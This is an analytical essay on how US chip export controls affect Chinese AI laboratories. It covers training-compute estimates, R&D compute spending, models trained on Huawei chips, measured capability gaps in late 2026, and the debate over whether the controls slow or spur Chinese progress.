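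Epoch AI estimates that the largest known American training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and American companies rarely publish their figures, so some later runs are probably larger. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, each run would need to finish in 90 days.

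| Model | Training FLOP | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 |
| Kimi K3 (15.5 to 33 trillion tokens assumed) | 0.97 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 to 6,700 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

ByteDance and Tencent each had enough H200s by August 2026 to train any of these Chinese models. A training run the size of Grok 4's is far harder and would take about six months on ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips.

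American companies have enough computing power to repeat large training runs. Lee (2025) calculated the capacity of what was then the world's largest data centre in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at that rate the data centre could have completed V4-Pro's main training run about every 17 hours.

More computation does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size, and V4-Pro is much better than V3 partly because DeepSeek changed the design and training data.

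### Experiments, practice and customers

The final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on computing. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared each company's spending with the cost of training its released models, which they estimated from the models' size and training data.

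| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on testing ideas at small scale, generating training data, and developing models they never released. MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

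To turn computation into money, Denain and Wu divide it by the chip's effective speed and multiply the resulting hours by a rental price. At 25% of an H800's peak speed and $2 an hour, both within their ranges, V4-Pro's main run would cost

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $22 million.

If DeepSeek released nothing else that year and divided its spending as Z.ai or MiniMax did, its whole research programme would have needed $100 million to $180 million of computing. (The lower speed would also raise the chip numbers in the earlier table by 60%. Denain and Wu chose it because the H800 exchanges data more slowly than the H100.)

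Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good attempts, takes a growing share of the budget. The model has to write out every attempt, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million small virtual machines in which K3 could practise or take tests. It also trained nine teacher models, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, then combined their skills in one model. DeepSeek likewise trained a specialist for each field before merging them into V4. The six-operations formula omits all of this work when it is applied only to the tokens from the main run.

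Serving customers uses the same chips as training. Answering a question takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a third of what training on a token takes. V4-Pro would therefore have to process about 100 trillion tokens for customers to use as much computation as its main training run. Ten million users each using 100,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 100 days. In July 2026, K3's popularity left Moonshot so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to genaiassembling.

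Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained about shortages for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI was spending huge amounts on next-generation research, while meeting customers' demand used up most of Alibaba's computing power. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be widening.

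These executives have reasons to emphasise the shortage, since it excuses a weaker model and supports requests to Washington and Beijing for more chips. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model is more useful evidence because it attributes a specific weakness, the model's narrower knowledge of the world, to using less training computation than the leading closed models. V4-Pro, which used about three times as much computation as V3, then came much closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge but did not catch up. That fits DeepSeek's explanation, though better training data probably helped too.

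### What a university can train

The two H200s that a Chinese university bought in October 2026 would take almost 400 years to complete V4-Pro's main training run. In a month, they could train a model with 1 billion weights on about 340 billion tokens. This is enough to compare two model designs at small scale, but not to test whether the better one stays better in a model a hundred times larger.

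American university groups can rarely train a leading model either, so the export controls are only part of the reason for this limit. The controls make it worse by raising prices, though Beijing's import restrictions and the US tariff probably account for some of the increase.

The evidence on Chinese universities consists mostly of individual purchases and rentals, so it cannot show how much computing power a typical group has. It does suggest that universities depend on large companies in a way that the companies do not depend on them. A university group can study and adapt an open model for a few thousand dollars, but companies decide which large models there are to study.

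### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have trained large models on their own hardware. In April 2025 Huawei published a report on Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights that it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 of its Ascend processors. Pangu Ultra uses all its weights for every token, so the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than V4-Pro's. Huawei claimed results competitive with DeepSeek's R1, which took less than half as much computation. On this comparison, finding enough Chinese chips was less of a problem than using them as efficiently as DeepSeek used Nvidia's.

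Two companies on the Entity List have also switched to Huawei hardware. iFlytek trains its Spark language models on it, and in January 2026 Zhipu announced an image generator, GLM-Image, that it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. An image generator needs much less computation than Zhipu's main language models.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with officials' encouragement and Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a successful run. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to run the finished model.

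Adapting an existing model is an intermediate step. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the weights in DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD, Huawei's name for a large group of tightly connected chips. At 16 bytes per weight, this training takes 25.6 terabytes of memory for V4-Pro. That would fill 200 of Huawei's 910C chips, so it fits in a single 384-chip system. Huawei's strategy of connecting many weaker chips suits this work well, and Chinese laboratories can probably do more of it on domestic hardware than the record of models trained from scratch suggests.

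### The gap in late 2026

On most public measures, the best Chinese models were three to seven months behind the best closed American ones in late 2026. Researchers usually measure this gap by how long ago the leading model had the follower's current score. Using this method, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177.

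How far K3 appears to trail American models depends heavily on the test. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave K3 a score of 57.1 in the summer, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous blog post by scaling01 (2026), calculates that these scores put K3 only about six weeks behind. But tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the index behind these scores. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, K3 scored below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

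Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is meant to avoid this problem. It estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability level that best fits all of a model's results. On this index, scaling01's preliminary estimate puts K3 four to five and a half months behind.

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the leading models since January, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also found that Chinese models, open or closed, had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies developed every leading model in that period.

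Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of the tasks models can complete, using the time a person would need. It found open models 4.4 months behind. The length of task that closed models can manage has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a closed model can handle tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. A researcher might be able to leave the closed model alone with a 12-hour job but the open one with a job of only seven.

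Hacking tests, such as the joint British and American assessment of K3 in July, show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US institute involved, also compared K3 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model for hacking a month earlier. K3 scored 32% at writing attacks on software flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and on average got six steps further in the simulated network attack. Chinese open models were improving quickly but had not caught up. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking.

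| Measure | Model or group | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, from January 2026 | Best open models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, length of task, September 2026 | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average |

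These figures may overstate how well the Chinese models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or focus on the skills that well-known tests measure.

The comparisons also leave out unreleased American models. Anthropic staff were using a version of Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, by late February 2026, and selected partners received it in April. The blogger scaling01 projected from past progress that a Chinese company would match it around the end of the year, nearly nine months after the April release. That delay is longer than K3's apparent lag of about five months because it measures how long Chinese companies need to reach the best American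 model from where they are now.

### Why the gap is smaller than the shortage suggests

Chinese laboratories are closer to the American ones than their computing power alone would predict. Suppose that leading companies use five times as much computation each year and that better methods make each operation three times as productive. Their effective computing power then grows 15-fold a year. A laboratory with the same methods but a tenth of the computation would be

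log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 years,

or about ten months, behind. Tenfold is a reasonable figure for the difference between companies, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

A lag of four months would mean only a 2.5-fold difference in effective computing power. Something else must then make up a factor of four. It could be better methods, training on the outputs of American models, or tests that overstate what Chinese models can do. But if the private tests are right and the lag is eight to ten months, little is left to explain. The argument that Chinese efficiency has overcome the controls therefore depends heavily on which tests are right. The calculation is rough, because the growth in productivity is an assumption and companies do not spend equal shares of their budgets on training.

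### Do the controls slow China down?

People who think the controls work argue that computing power matters more than ingenuity. In its essay, Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' chips might keep up, and doubts that any is enough.

A Chinese laboratory short of chips could invent better methods, but developing them requires experiments that need chips. The companies with the most computing power also pay more, which helps them attract good researchers. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models and the laws that predict how models improve with size.

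A laboratory with less computing power can copy what the leaders do, and some do. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. But copying takes time, and the leaders keep improving meanwhile. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods just as easily, especially when the Chinese publish them.

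The third way is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI considers it the most promising and guesses that it could reduce the disadvantage several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

The controls should also matter more as training runs grow. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that it could buy legally. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run that needs 160,000 H100s for three months would be followed a year later by one that needs 800,000 for the same period. A company can't assemble that many from smugglers and scattered data centres, and under the November rule it can no longer rent a large foreign cluster without a licence.

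Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations. SMIC's manufacturing improvements will contribute little to this, because its next process fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei will have to put more or larger pieces of silicon into each chip, which raises costs and the risk of defects. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from almost sevenfold now to about 17.5-fold in 2027.

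### Do they spur it on?

Those who disagree cite how much Chinese laboratories have achieved with limited hardware. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concludes that China's open approach lets it innovate close to the frontier despite significant shortages of computing power. It adds that some Chinese advances in model design and training have become industry standards. The commission generally favours a firm policy towards China, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate Chinese success. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies turned to open, "good enough" models because US controls kept the best chips from them.

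The technical evidence for greater efficiency is strong. Standard attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, makes four times as many comparisons when a text doubles in length. The model also has to keep data on every earlier token in memory. DeepSeek compressed this data in V4. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens, although it has more active weights. The lower memory use is especially valuable to Chinese chipmakers because fast memory is the hardest thing for them to obtain.

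Moonshot took another approach in K3, where three-quarters of the layers replace the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary. The other layers keep a form of attention that needs more computation, so that the model can still look up details. Together with changes to the rest of the model and its training, this made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, according to Moonshot's technical report. K3 can also save computing power by improving other programs. In one test, it rewrote a central piece of DeepSeek's attention software to run in 55% less time.

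*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports another large gain. Before the final stages of training, the new model performed about as well as V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, with 8 or 16 billion active weights instead of 49 billion. It therefore needs between a sixth and a third as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek attributes the gain partly to better training data.

None of this shows that the controls caused the improvements. American companies also want cheaper models, because they pay for every token their customers use, and Jin and colleagues found only an association between the controls and Chinese research on efficiency. A Chinese company's gains over its previous model also don't show that it is more efficient than its American rivals, which publish too little for a comparison. Moonshot improved its efficiency 2.5-fold in a year when, if the usual trend held, the leading American laboratories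 increased their computation fivefold and also improved their methods.

Efficient methods would also be more useful to a laboratory with more chips. If Moonshot had ten times as many, it could still use K3's design and train a larger model with it. Scarcity helped Chinese laboratories overall only if it led to discoveries they would otherwise have missed, and if those discoveries outweigh the lost computing power. Without scarcity, DeepSeek might have missed the methods it published, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they outweigh the computing power lost.

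The claim about domestic chips is stronger. Chinese customers have bought far more from Huawei since the United States restricted Nvidia's sales to China, and Huawei can spend the revenue on better products. But Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019 and the Chinese government set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014, well before the chip controls of 2022. The chip controls create customers for Huawei, but the controls on equipment and memory stop it from supplying them all, which leaves Chinese laboratories short of chips in the meantime.

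Both sides can therefore be partly right. The controls have probably encouraged efficient methods and domestic chips while leaving Chinese laboratories further behind than they would otherwise be, though how much further is unknown.

### Interests, and what a fair comparison would need

Many of those who argue about export controls have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and benefits from the view that controls only help Huawei. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls and competes with the laboratories they restrict. Huawei benefits because the controls shield it from foreign competition, and Chinese developers benefit when investors think they are resourceful and officials think they are short of chips. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to prefer published accounts and technical data to public statements.

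A fair comparison would begin with how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which is probably fewer than American companies bought. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue brings further investment. The French developer Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips freely but still has much less computing power than OpenAI.

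Low revenue is partly a result of the shortage, however, because Moonshot couldn't take money from the subscribers it turned away. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have large profits from other businesses, and Chinese buyers pay well above world prices for restricted chips, so at least some would have bought more chips without the controls. Beijing might have limited their purchases anyway to protect Huawei, as it did with the H200 in 2026.

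The comparison would also have to include what American laboratories gained from Chinese methods such as GRPO, which might have come later without the pressure on DeepSeek. It would need to separate the effects of the controls from those of distillation, which Chinese laboratories could have used whether or not they had enough chips.

Comparing companies that the controls affected differently would be more informative than comparing whole countries. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and Moonshot has not, yet both had leading open models in 2026. This suggests that a listing alone does not cripple a laboratory, but two companies are too few for a conclusion, and Zhipu could rent computing power from others. The November rule may provide a better test because it should hurt companies that train on large foreign clusters more than those that train inside China. If the rule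 matters, the first group's models should fall behind the second's during 2027.
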